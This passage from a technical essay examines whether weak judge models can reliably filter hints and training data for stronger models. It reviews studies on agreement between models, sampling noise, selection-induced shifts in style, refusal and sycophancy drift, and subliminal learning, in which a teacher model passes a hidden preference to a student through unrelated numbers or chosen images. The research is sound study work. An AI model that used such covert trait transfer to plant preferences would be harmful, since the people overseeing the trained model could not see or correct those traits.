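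The 3B model also did better when trained on a mixture of the two sets than on either set alone. It scored 45.9 with one long trace for every four short solutions, compared with 43.4 with short solutions alone. A filter that scored each example separately and kept only the better kind would have missed this improvement.

All these scores come from models after training, so they compare trained models of different sizes. Models might agree more or less about how much data helps when it is in the prompt, which is all an uplift filter's judge can measure.

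### Agreement about help in the prompt

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models the beginnings of reasoning traces from 12 stronger models and let them finish the problems. They revealed more and more of each trace and averaged each weak model's accuracy over all the lengths. This score leaves out the weak model's unaided accuracy, but that doesn't affect the ranking of the stronger models because they were all scored on the same problems.

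The two main judges, Phi-3-Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Llama-3.2-1B, ranked authors similarly by how helpful their traces were, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A stronger 7B model's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.80 to 0.96. On a smaller set of problems, rankings from several other stronger models correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.74 to 0.93. Leakage, at least in its simplest form, does not seem to explain this agreement. When Roytburg and colleagues used only the parts of traces before the correct answer first appeared, the ranking of authors stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

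A weak judge therefore seems well suited to choosing an author model. It is less clear that it can choose among one author's hints, because the rankings of author models average over thousands of traces, so differences between single traces cancel out. The same happens when data recipes are compared.

Of the 12 authors, GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems but ranked 11th for helpfulness to the weak judges. Across all the authors, accuracy and helpfulness had a correlation of −0.39. The strongest available author may therefore not write the most usable text, at least when weak models are the readers.

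Agreement between models also doesn't show that the text they read is correct. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) found that one model's reasoning often leads other models to the same answer. The study measured whether the answers matched, not whether they were correct, so a persuasive mistake could also produce a match. An uplift filter avoids this problem by checking whether final answers are correct.

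The RLAD experiments of Qu and colleagues come closer to testing single hints. On two sets of school maths problems, most combinations of hint writer and solver showed no improvement. Accuracy rose only when o4-mini wrote fairly long hints and the solver was Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-4B, because smaller solvers could not use them. This comparison changed the solver but kept the same hint writer, so a judge too weak to use the hints would have rejected ones that help a stronger solver.

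A solver that is capable enough on one kind of problem may not be capable enough on another. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, before any RLAD training, on three harder benchmarks. The last column shows its accuracy with the best of four hints for each problem.

| Benchmark | No hint | Average over four hints | Best of four hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 33.75% | 36.25% | 40.00% |
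| DeepScaleR Hard | 20.21% | 22.14% | 32.50% |
| AMC 2023 | 86.41% | 78.01% | 84.53% |

On AMC 2023, the hints lowered the solver's accuracy by more than eight points. Even the best of the four hints left it slightly below its unaided accuracy, although picking the best result afterwards tends to overstate accuracy. The solver already did well on this benchmark, so hints could help it only a little but could easily distract it. After RLAD trained the same solver to use hints, the hints raised its accuracy on AMC 2023 from 87.25% to 88.35%. Testing hints on a model can therefore be a poor way to measure their usefulness before the model is trained to use them, and a reasonable way afterwards. A filter that runs only once, at the start, relies on the untrained model.

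In the opposite direction, Qu and colleagues gave o4-mini hints from RLAD's trained hint generator. Its accuracy rose from 80.38% to 85.83%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 84.77% to 90.00%. The generator had been trained using data filtered with GPT-4.1-mini and rewards from a 1.7B solver, yet its hints helped a much stronger model. This is the most encouraging result for the third premise.

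This test is somewhat circular, however, because o4-mini also wrote the generator's first training examples and was therefore given text modelled on its own. The result also covers only the average effect of the hints, so it doesn't show that the hints most useful to the weak solver were also the most useful to o4-mini.

### Feedback trained on a weaker solver's success

Several projects train a model to give feedback, reward it when a weak solver improves, and then test the feedback on a stronger solver. The weak solver functions much like a judge model, because its success determines which feedback the system reinforces.

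In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, a model that reads a program and suggests corrections. The critic and the solver, which writes and revises the programs, both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. The critic received a reward when the solver's revised program passed its tests. They then paired the trained critic with GPT-4o, which solved more than twice as many problems as Qwen2.5-Coder on CodeContests, the hardest benchmark. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one round of feedback, averaged over five runs.

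| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder with untrained critic | Qwen2.5-Coder with trained critic | GPT-4o with untrained critic | GPT-4o with trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 8.4 | 11.8 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 32.1 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 33.4 |
| MBPP+ | 77.8 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 77.8 |

On CodeContests, most of the improvement carried over to GPT-4o, which solved 20.6% of the problems without feedback, 23.0% after one round with the trained critic and 25.5% after five. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, GPT-4o solved 77.7% without feedback. The untrained critic lowered that score, and the trained critic mainly avoided this harm.

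LiveCodeBench is an exception, because training the critic on Qwen2.5-Coder's corrections made its feedback slightly better for that solver but two points worse for GPT-4o. After five rounds with GPT-4o, the trained critic was still behind the untrained one, at 34.1% against 35.5%. This difference could be due to chance, but a developer who looked only at the weak solver's results would not have seen it.

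Xie and colleagues also paired untrained critics and solvers of different sizes. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one lowered the solver's success rate by 9% in relative terms, one left it unchanged and one raised it by 30%. These figures are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that critics weaker than their solvers usually make results worse. The pairings test whether a weak author can help a stronger solver, which a developer with a strong author and a weak judge doesn't need to know.

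*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) describes a similar approach in which a small model writes advice for a larger one. Advisors trained with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the reader also helped models from another company. Their advice raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average reward from 0.433 to 0.836 on a task about review length, and Claude 4.5 Haiku's score from 40.2 to 45.1 on a translation benchmark. The review task is the less demanding test, because any capable model can presumably follow advice about length. The advice was still most useful to the model the advisor had been trained with.

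*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) takes this last point further and trains each critic for a particular solver. A critique earns credit only if it identifies a real weakness, the solver acts on it, and the revision improves that specific aspect. The method alternates between training the critic and the solver because feedback that suits the solver at the start may no longer suit it after it improves. The same argument applies to a data filter whose judge stays fixed while the trained model improves.

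### Measuring the agreement on single hints

None of these experiments compares how much each hint helps a weak judge with how much it helps the stronger model that would train on it. A developer could measure both models' uplift on a few hundred hints and correlate the results before filtering the rest.

The result would need careful reading, because sampling error lowers the correlation. Suppose the two models agree perfectly, true uplifts have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and both models succeed about half the time. With 16 rollouts per condition, which give a standard error of 17.7 points, the expected correlation between the two models is only

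10² / (10² + 17.7²) ≈ 0.24

The correlation would be 0.56 with 64 rollouts and 0.84 with 256. A developer who saw a correlation of 0.24 might conclude that the judge was useless when it was ideal.

The remedy is to compare each model with itself, as Coleman and colleagues did with reruns of the same network. The developer measures each model's uplifts twice, with fresh rollouts and a fresh baseline, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of measurements. Dividing the correlation between the models by the geometric mean of their self-correlations gives an estimate of their true agreement. If the models correlate at 0.15 with each other and each correlates at 0.24 with itself, the estimate is 0.15 / 0.24 ≈ 0.63. With self-correlations this low, a few hundred hints would give only a rough estimate, so it would be better to test fewer hints with more rollouts each.

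## Which examples a weaker judge wrongly keeps or rejects

More rollouts can't correct the errors of a judge that gains from different hints than the trained model does.

### The pull towards easy problems

A logistic model, a standard way to relate ability to test results, shows how this can happen. It gives each solver an ability a and each problem a difficulty d:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

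A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 3 higher succeeds 95% of the time. Suppose the judge has ability 0, the trained model has ability 3, and each hint lowers a problem's difficulty by 1.

| Problem difficulty | Uplift for the weak judge | Uplift for the strong trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +23 points | +3 points |
| 2 | +15 points | +15 points |
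| 3 | +7 points | +23 points |
| 5 | +1 point | +15 points |

At difficulty 3, the hint raises the judge's success rate from 5% to 12% and the trained model's from 50% to 73%. At difficulty 0, it raises the judge's from 50% to 73%, but the trained model already succeeds 95% of the time without it. A filter that requires the judge to improve by 10 points therefore keeps the hint at difficulty 0, which the trained model hardly needs, and rejects the hint at difficulty 3, which would help it most.

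With a threshold of zero and unlimited rollouts, the judge would keep both hints, because both uplifts are positive. With 16 rollouts per condition, a rule that accepts any increase keeps the easy problem's hint 88% of the time and the hard problem's hint 66% of the time. Requiring four extra successes lowers these rates to 53% and 7%. The stricter threshold reduces false passes, but it also makes the preference for easy problems much stronger.

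A developer could instead measure the change in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which is exactly 1 for every hint in this model. But the judge would fail all 16 unhinted rollouts on the hard problem 46% of the time, which leaves the log odds undefined. Measuring the change equally precisely on both problems would also take about 3.5 times as many rollouts on the hard problem as on the easy one.

This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that one number describes a solver's ability, that a hint makes a problem easier by the same amount for every solver, and that hints never do harm. Some real results show a similar pattern. *SKILLS* (2026) tested written guidance for telecommunications tasks. The model with the highest unaided score (73.0%) gained the least on average, at 5.4 points, but the guidance still helped with complex cases.

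Other results don't fit a single scale of ability. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) varied how much structure it imposed on models' work. A leading chat model did best with light structure and a leading reasoning model with strict structure, while a model with 2 billion parameters was about equally stable with either. In *Hint Tuning*, the effect of hints didn't change steadily as they got longer, which also fits poorly with a fixed reduction in difficulty, though chance may explain part of it.

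### Useful hints that the judge rejects

Some problems are too hard for the judge whatever help it gets. In the problem about the divisors of 2025, RLAD's hint tells the solver which subsets to count. The solver must still take the 32,768 subsets, subtract the 4,096 that lack a multiple of 3⁴ and the 1,024 that lack a multiple of 5², and add back the 256 it subtracted twice. A judge that always forgets the last step answers 27/32 instead of 109/128. It fails every rollout with or without the hint, so the filter rejects the hint even though it brought the judge within one step of the answer.

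Such cases may be common. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of written instructions and scripts, and the models failed some of its tasks even with skills. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed 1,531 pairings of a task with an agent. In 921 of them, every run without the skill scored zero. The skill raised the score in 402 of these and left 519 at zero. For those 519, we can't tell from the scores whether the skill was useless or the task was out of reach. Each pairing had at most three runs per condition, so some of the zeros are also due to bad luck.

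The judge may also reject a useful hint because it already solves the problem every time without it. Suppose a developer tests the hint "Square the sum" on two numbers with sum 5 and product 6. Even a weak judge can work out that the numbers are 2 and 3 and answer 13, so the hint gives no uplift. If the product is 3, as in the original problem, the numbers involve √13 and the same hint could help a lot. In Zhang and Long's data, 210 pairings had perfect scores without the skill, so the skill could not have raised them. A small judge that specialises in maths can also reject hints that a larger general model needs, because it may be better at maths despite being weaker overall.

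The filter rejects advanced hints that the judge can't apply. Suppose the problem is to count the subsets of {1, …, 10} whose sum is divisible by 5. The answer is 208, including the empty subset. A weak judge might get this right in 5 of 16 rollouts by adding the numbers one at a time and tallying remainders. The hint "Evaluate a generating function at the fifth roots of unity" gives a much shorter solution that works just as well for {1, …, 2000}. But a judge that makes mistakes with complex numbers might succeed in only 1 of 16 rollouts with the hint, and the filter would classify it as harmful.

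*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that models did better when the prompt contained worked solutions they had written themselves than when it contained the dataset's own solutions, even when some of theirs had wrong answers. This advantage was smaller for Qwen3-14B than for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the stronger model could make better use of unfamiliar reasoning.

*The Harness Effect* (2026), an industry paper, measured how performance changed when a company added software to organise its models' steps and tools. Across 48 combinations of a model and a type of task, performance improved in 30 and got worse in 7, all involving the three smaller models. Six of those 7 were in the types of task that relied most on the new software, where the leading models improved most. A small model used as the judge would therefore have rejected help that was especially valuable to larger models.

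A judge may also understand a hint but not follow it. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues, 2026) scored how closely agents followed the instructions in skills. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0, while several cheaper models scored only 57 to 60. The researchers work for a company that runs a registry of skills, but this result doesn't obviously favour its product. If a judge ignores half of a hint, its uplift is a poor measure of the hint's value to a model that follows all of it.

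### Hints that help only the judge

A weak judge can also gain a great deal from an elementary reminder. If it counts 1 as a prime, it will get 78 instead of 77 for the sum of the primes below 20. The hint "1 is not a prime number" might raise its success rate from 0% to 100%, but a strong model would learn nothing from it. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked examples helped weaker or older models reason, but mainly showed capable recent models the expected answer format.

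Other hints correct a habit of one particular judge. Suppose the judge solves the problem about divisors correctly but rounds 109/128 to 0.85, which the checker rejects. The hint "Leave the answer as a fraction" would have a large uplift, even though another judge of the same general ability might never round its answers. Such a hint may help only one judge, whereas an elementary reminder may also help other weak models.

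In the opposite case, a hint helps every model because the problem omits something the checker requires. Zhang and Long found three such tasks in SkillsBench. One asks for the distance between earthquakes and a plate boundary, and the checker accepts only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value. Of the three methods the researchers tried, only the map projection named in the skill passed, and the task description doesn't name it. The three tasks had an average uplift of 68.4 points and made up 17% of the total uplift, though they were only 4% of the pairings. A stronger judge would make the same mistake, so the developer has to correct the task description.

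Which examples the judge keeps also depends on how a developer runs it without the hint. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much models gain from writing out their reasoning before they answer, compared with two baselines. In the first, they asked for only the final answer, but many models wrote out their reasoning anyway. In the second, they began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 tokens.

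For about one in five pairs of models, changing the baseline reversed which one gained more. Sampling error can't explain this, because each model's gain was highly repeatable. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, gained 2.7 points on competition maths with the first baseline and 16.0 with the second.

These experiments did not involve hints, but an uplift filter can have the same problem. If a judge normally answers at once but a hint prompts it to show its working, the measured benefit of the hint will include the benefit of reasoning. A trained model that always reasons would not get that extra benefit from the hint. The developer should therefore give the judge the same instructions and room to reason with and without the hint, and let it reason in both cases if the trained model will.

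### One third of problems change category

Lu and colleagues measured how much a problem's difficulty category depends on the model attempting it. They took 15,470 maths problems that GPT-5-nano did not solve every time and had GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-120b each attempt every problem eight times. They classed a problem as too hard if a model never solved it, too easy if it always did, and useful for reinforcement learning if the results were mixed. Switching models changed the category of 32.3% of the problems.

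A filter that used GPT-5-nano to choose problems for gpt-oss-120b would thus misjudge many of them. The share it would misjudge in the whole pool is probably lower, because the researchers had already removed the problems that GPT-5-nano always solved, which were most of the original pool. Some problems would also have changed category if the same model had attempted them again. The experiment measures difficulty without hints, so it shows that the two models have different room for improvement, but not how often they would disagree about whether a hint helps.

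A tight limit on response length can also make a judge effectively weaker. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from about 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of these problems that it never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Under a tight limit, a long hint or a method that takes more steps may fail only because the judge runs out of tokens.

A problem placed in the wrong category can still be useful for training. Lu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek v4 Flash, a stronger model, on the problems they had selected for gpt-oss-120b, without filtering them again. Its average score on eight maths benchmarks rose from 72.4% to 77.9%.

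### Repaired and broken answers

An average uplift can be close to zero because hints do nothing or because their benefits and harms cancel. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, counted the two separately. They trained a small model to write a hint for each question about an image, such as which detail to check, without giving the answer. The repair rate R is the share of previously wrong answers that become right with the hint, and the harm rate H is the share of previously right answers that become wrong. If B is the accuracy without hints, then

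change in accuracy = (1 − B) × R − B × H

On 1,145 questions from the benchmark A-OKVQA, giving hints to Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repaired 121 answers and broke 33, a net gain of 7.7 percentage points. The same hints repaired 26 answers and broke 24 for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its accuracy rose by only 0.17 points. A filter based only on this average would treat the hints as having almost no effect, although 50 answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

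Not all of those changes were due to the hints. When Hou and colleagues ran Flash Lite a second time without hints, it corrected about 16 of its earlier errors and got about 20 questions wrong that it had first answered correctly. Most of the 24 answers that Flash changed from right to wrong could also be ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers did not run Flash a second time without hints.

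They reused hints in this way for three pairs of models on two benchmarks.

| Hints written for | Reused on | Gains on A-OKVQA (weaker / stronger model) | Gains on RealWorldQA (weaker / stronger model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.5 Opus | +6.0 / +0.6 | +6.4 / +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +7.7 / +0.2 | +11.5 / +5.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | GPT-5.2 | +3.8 / +0.9 | +5.6 / +6.2 |

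The stronger models answered 90–92% of the A-OKVQA questions correctly without hints, but only about 77% of those in RealWorldQA. At 92% accuracy, spoiling 1% of the correct answers cancels the gain from repairing about 11% of the errors, so even good hints can hardly raise the average. The RealWorldQA results suggest that hints written for a weaker model can still help a stronger one when it has enough errors to correct. Claude 4.5 Opus is a partial exception, because the hints repaired a third of its errors on RealWorldQA but also spoiled 8.7% of its correct answers.

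Harm can only appear on problems the solver can already solve. In *Signal or Noise?* (2026), adding skills to coding agents lowered success on easy web development tasks by 4.0 to 10.7 points, depending on the model, with no consistent loss on harder tasks. Zhang and Long found no single task in SkillsBench with a statistically significant loss. But the pairings that seemed to get worse still lost an average of 6.9 points on held-out runs, so some of the harm was real.

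MagicBeanStalk's effectivity test preferably uses a student that has never solved the problem. That student's score can't fall, so the test can't detect worked examples that would mislead a stronger model. Hou and colleagues trained their hint writer with a reward of 1 when a hint turned a wrong answer right and −1 when it turned a right answer wrong, and half of the training questions were ones that the solver already answered correctly. A data filter could likewise include some problems that the judge can solve and set a separate limit on how many right answers turn wrong.

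### Choosing and combining judges

The most direct remedy is to use a judge whose ability is close to the trained model's, though in the logistic example the two don't have to be equal. This table shows the uplift that judges of different abilities would measure.

| Judge's ability | Hint for a problem of difficulty 0 | Hint for a problem of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +23 points | +7 points |
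| 1 | +15 points | +15 points |
| 2 | +7 points | +23 points |
| 3 (the trained model) | +3 points | +23 points |

Any judge with an ability above 1 ranks these two hints in the right order. A developer who has only a weak judge could instead test the hint on an easier problem that uses the same method. This works only if the judge can apply the method, and it doesn't remove hints that are useful only to the judge.

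Using several judges, from weak to strong, covers a wider range of problems than using one. MagicBeanStalk keeps a hint if it helps any one judge. This keeps advanced hints that only the stronger judges can use, but it also keeps "1 is not a prime number" if that helps only the weakest judge, and each additional judge makes it more likely that a useless hint passes by chance. Requiring every judge to improve could exclude every advanced hint, because the weakest judge may be unable to use any of them.

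A better approach is to look at how uplift changes along the ladder. In the table, the hint for the easy problem gives less uplift as the judges get stronger, while the hint for the hard problem gives more. A developer could reject hints whose benefit disappears near the top of the ladder and keep those whose benefit grows. But the trend among the judges may not continue to a trained model that differs in kind from them, as the results of *It's Not the Capability* suggest.

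Using judges from several model families helps with a different error, which comes from habits peculiar to one model. If a hint about fractions helps only one of three similarly capable judges, it probably corrects a habit of that judge. Using a single judge carries the same risk as using a single frozen student in Macina and colleagues' experiments, where the tutors could adapt to that student's quirks.

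Whether a hint helps a model can depend heavily on the type of model. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) asked models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and gave them hints in ordinary English about the relevant theorem or strategy. The hints helped two general-purpose DeepSeek models but substantially reduced the success of two Goedel models specialised in formal proofs. A filter with a Goedel judge would therefore have rejected hints that a general-purpose model could use, and a filter with a DeepSeek judge would have kept hints that hurt the specialised models.

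Models from different families also share many weaknesses. Hou and colleagues compared the errors of three small models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For each pair, both models failed on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. When both failed, a grader attributed the failure to the same type of mistake 71–76% of the time. Requiring judges from different families to agree therefore removes many quirks of individual models, but three weak judges may still all need the same elementary reminder.

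The developer can directly check the judges' choices only by testing hints on the trained model, or one very like it. That model could attempt problems with and without their hints, using a random sample of 100 kept hints and 100 rejected ones. With 16 rollouts per hint in each condition, this takes 6,400 rollouts. Testing only the kept hints would reveal reminders that the trained model doesn't need, but not the advanced hints that the filter rejected.

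The developer should also divide the sample by whether the judge failed every unhinted rollout, solved every one, or had mixed results. The judge's verdicts may be reliable for the mixed group but nearly useless for the other two. If many of the hints it rejected on problems it never solved without a hint do help the trained model, the developer can send all hints for those problems to a stronger judge and keep using the weaker one for the rest.

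## What the trained model picks up from the selection

Training on the kept hints can have unwanted results even if a developer has confirmed that they help the trained model. The kept hints may differ from the rest of the pool in length, style or kind of advice, and the model learns those features along with the intended skill. The fourth premise of the argument for the filter is that learning these extra features does little harm.

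### Choosing examples changes their weights

Before filtering, every example in the pool has equal weight in training. The filter sets the weight of rejected examples to zero, which gives the remaining examples a larger share and so changes the mix of the data. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) describes data selection as this kind of reweighting.

Let kᵢ be the probability that hint i passes. Let aᵢ be 1 if the hint has some feature, such as being a step-by-step recipe, and 0 if it doesn't. In a large pool, the share of kept hints with the feature is approximately

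Σ kᵢaᵢ / Σ kᵢ = ā + Cov(k, a) / k̄

Here ā is the feature's share of the pool and k̄ is the average pass probability. The covariance Cov(k, a) is positive if hints with the feature pass more often than other hints and negative if they pass less often. The last term is the shift caused by selection, so a filter can make a feature more common without measuring it.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 hints are step-by-step recipes, and 80% of them pass the filter, compared with 40% of the other 700. The filter keeps 240 recipes and 280 other hints, so recipes rise from 30% of the pool to 46% of the kept set. This 16-point shift is the covariance between being a recipe and passing (0.084) divided by the average pass rate (0.52). If recipes average 120 words and other hints average 20, the average hint also grows from 50 words to 66, even though the filter doesn't select for length.

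Filtering can almost eliminate a rare kind of hint. If 5% of the pool consists of advanced hints that the judge can seldom apply, and 10% of these pass compared with 50% of the rest, advanced hints make up only about 1% of the kept set.

The shift also accumulates over repeated rounds of training and filtering. In the recipe example, the filter doubles the ratio of recipes to other hints, from 3:7 to 6:7. If a hint writer trained on the kept hints reproduces that mix, and the developer filters its output with the same judge, recipes make up 63% of the kept hints after the second round and 77% after the third.

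Reducing false passes can make the shift larger. The next table assumes that 30% of the hints are recipes and the rest are brief strategic remarks. It also assumes that the judge succeeds 50% of the time without a hint, 60% with a remark and 70% with a recipe, so every hint is useful.

| Rollouts in each condition | Rule | Recipes that pass | Remarks that pass | Recipes in the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
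| 16 | Any increase | 84% | 65% | 36% |
| 16, then a fresh 16 | Any increase both times | 71% | 43% | 41% |
| 16 | At least 4 more successes | 46% | 25% | 44% |
| 64 | At least 13 more successes | 52% | 14% | 62% |

The last rule was the best at excluding useless hints in the earlier pool of 200 helpful and 800 useless ones, but here it more than doubles the share of recipes. Perfect measurement wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the result depends on the threshold. With unlimited rollouts, all the hints pass a threshold of zero and the mix stays the same, but only recipes pass a threshold of 15 points.

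Whether a shift does harm depends on its cause. If recipes also help the trained model more than remarks do, a set with more recipes is better training data. If the judge gains more from recipes only because it can't work out the steps itself, the training set will contain too many recipes.

### Similar task scores, different behaviour

Zeng and colleagues also explain why a change in the mix can affect behaviour that the developer isn't measuring. Compared with one small training step on a random selection, the same step on the chosen examples changes behaviour by approximately

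−η × J × (ḡ_selected − ḡ_random)

where η is the learning rate, each ḡ is the average gradient of a selection, and J describes how measures of behaviour, such as the refusal rate, respond to each parameter. Two selections can improve maths scores equally while their average gradients differ in a direction that affects refusals.

To measure such differences, Zeng and colleagues assembled about 300,000 instructions with responses, covering general conversation, maths, code and refusals of unsafe requests. They fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on subsets of this pool, using the same settings and number of training tokens each time, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

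One selector picked examples at random. Another chose the examples that the model currently predicted worst (loss selection), a third chose those with the highest quality ratings, and a fourth tried to cover many topics. The researchers also designed a constrained selector, which limits changes in the mix. The table shows the results when each selector kept 10% of the pool. All columns except average length are percentages or scores out of 100. "Sycophancy errors" are cases where the model agreed with a user's false premise or leading opinion.

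| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average length in tokens | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Topic diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| Constrained | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 25.2 |

Models trained on data selected by loss and by quality scored within 0.8 points of each other on tasks, but the rates at which they refused harmful requests differed by 8.2 points. A developer who looked only at task scores would have seen little difference between the two selection methods.

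The researchers then labelled the selected examples and calculated an enrichment ratio for each feature, which is its share of the selection divided by its share of the pool. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. In the recipe example, the ratio is 0.46 / 0.30, or about 1.5.

| Feature | Loss selection | Quality selection | Topic diversity | Constrained selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 1.42 | 1.68 | 1.07 | 1.12 |
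| Refusal language | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Hedging | 1.18 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Agreement with the user's premise | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Some of these ratios match the models' behaviour well. The selections with the most long answers produced the models with the longest answers, and selections with more examples that agree with the user produced models with more sycophancy errors. The match is weaker for refusals, because loss selection increased the share of refusal language by a quarter, yet the model refused harmful requests less often and harmless ones more often. The ratio counts refusals regardless of the request, so it can't show whether a model will learn to refuse the right ones.

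Zeng and colleagues also combine the changes in behaviour into a single drift score, which ranges from 0.13 for the constrained selector to 0.42 for loss selection. They define the score by dividing each change by the variation between random seeds and combining the results like distances. But loss selection reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.3 points, which alone would put the score above 0.42 unless refusal rates varied by about 10 points between seeds. With that much variation, the reported changes in refusals would be smaller than the noise. The published scores probably use some other scaling, so the separate measures are a better guide. Those measures also need some caution, because the results table gives the variation between seeds only for the task score.

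The constrained selector starts with an ordinary score for each example and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the selection and the pool:

penalty = ρ × ‖average features of the selection − average features of the pool‖²

The features include answer length, refusals, hedging and agreement with the user, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The constrained selector lost only 0.2 points on tasks compared with quality selection, and all four behaviours in the table returned most of the way to their levels under random selection.

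Balancing topics alone reduced the measured drift in answer length only from 12.3 to 10.8, while balancing style reduced it to 4.4 and the full set of constraints reduced it to 3.1. A developer who checks only that filtered hints still cover algebra, geometry and combinatorics in the right proportions could therefore miss a large change in how the hints are written.

None of these selectors compared a judge's success with and without an example, so the experiment did not test an uplift filter. It shows that selecting for one property can change several others, but not which properties an uplift filter would change. The size of the effect might also differ, because an enrichment ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of the pool that the filter keeps. This limit is 10 for a filter that keeps 10%, but under 2 for the filter in the recipe example, which keeps 52%. The limit on distortion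 is therefore lower for a lenient uplift filter than for the selectors in this study, but it may be as high for a strict one.

### Models that learn to give themselves hints

Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* that a model can pick up a habit from hints in its training data while learning the mathematics. They generated reasoning traces with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking while a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the work with a reference solution. When the reasoning stalled, the system cut the trace back to the last useful paragraph and inserted a hint, rewritten to sound like the model's own thinking. If the model stalled again, the next hint revealed more. The weakest hints gave only the next goal, and the strongest carried out the step where the model was stuck.

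The system completed traces for 2,130 of 2,500 competition problems, and 1,362 of these traces contained at least one hint. The researchers fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct on them. For comparison, they trained the same model on unedited traces from the same reasoning model.

After training, the small model worked without a tutor, but it still wrote passages in the style of the hints. These passages appeared in 30.5% of its attempts at proofs and 22.2% of its attempts at AIME problems, while models trained on traces without hints never wrote them. The hints made up less than 5% of the training tokens but accounted for a fifth to a quarter of the initial training loss, because the untrained model predicted them much less accurately than the rest of the text.

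The model trained on hints also scored higher than the model trained on unedited traces, both on AIME (64.4% compared with 60.6%) and on proofs (an average of 1.15 out of 7 compared with 0.97). The self-written hints may not have caused this improvement. Attempts that contained them scored half a point higher on average, but most of that advantage disappeared when Mahdavi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem. The model tended to write hints on problems near the limit of its ability, where a good score was possible anyway. The researchers could have tested the hints' effect more directly by training on the same traces but excluding the hints from the loss, but they did not.

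Filtering the traces reduced the model's habit of writing its own hints. The researchers removed 219 of the 2,009 traces used for the main model because they contained hints at the highest level without any progress. The share of proof attempts with self-written hints fell from 30.5% to 23.1%, and the number of attempts that ended normally, out of 1,440, rose from 820 to 927. The average proof score hardly changed, from 1.15 to 1.14, so most of the effect would not have been visible from the score alone, as in the experiment on selectors.

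This filter used a record of how each trace was made, and the tutor was stronger than both the model that wrote the traces and the model trained on them. The study therefore shows that a model can copy the form of hints, but it doesn't show what a weaker judge would select. If the judge mostly passed hints of one form, such as elementary reminders, a model trained to reproduce text containing those hints would probably copy that form.

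The risk is greatest for a system like RLAD, whose hint writer imitates the hints that pass the filter. MagicBeanStalk uses its worked examples only as patterns for new problems, so a shift in their wording should matter less than a shift in their subject or method.

### Traits that readers can't see in the data

A developer can find recipes and long answers by reading the data, but in subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tell a teacher model that its favourite colour is emerald and then have it generate numbers. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers without the instruction, and the student often becomes more likely to name emerald, or a related colour such as green, as its favourite.

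Zhao and Zhong found such effects within Qwen2.5, Qwen3-VL, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2. In Qwen2.5, traits also passed through data other than numbers, including solutions to school maths problems and Python code. The student's trait often differed somewhat from the teacher's. In 75% of the tests, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In every experiment, teacher and student started from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model's parameters).

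In those experiments, the teacher wrote the data. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing among existing data is enough to transfer a preference. They took 8,000 photographs with captions written by people and made eight versions of each that differed only slightly in cropping, brightness, colour and compression. For each photograph, a "curator" model fine-tuned to prefer owls kept the version for which it assigned the human caption the highest probability. They then trained students to caption the selected images and asked them, without any images, to choose a favourite from a list of eight animals.

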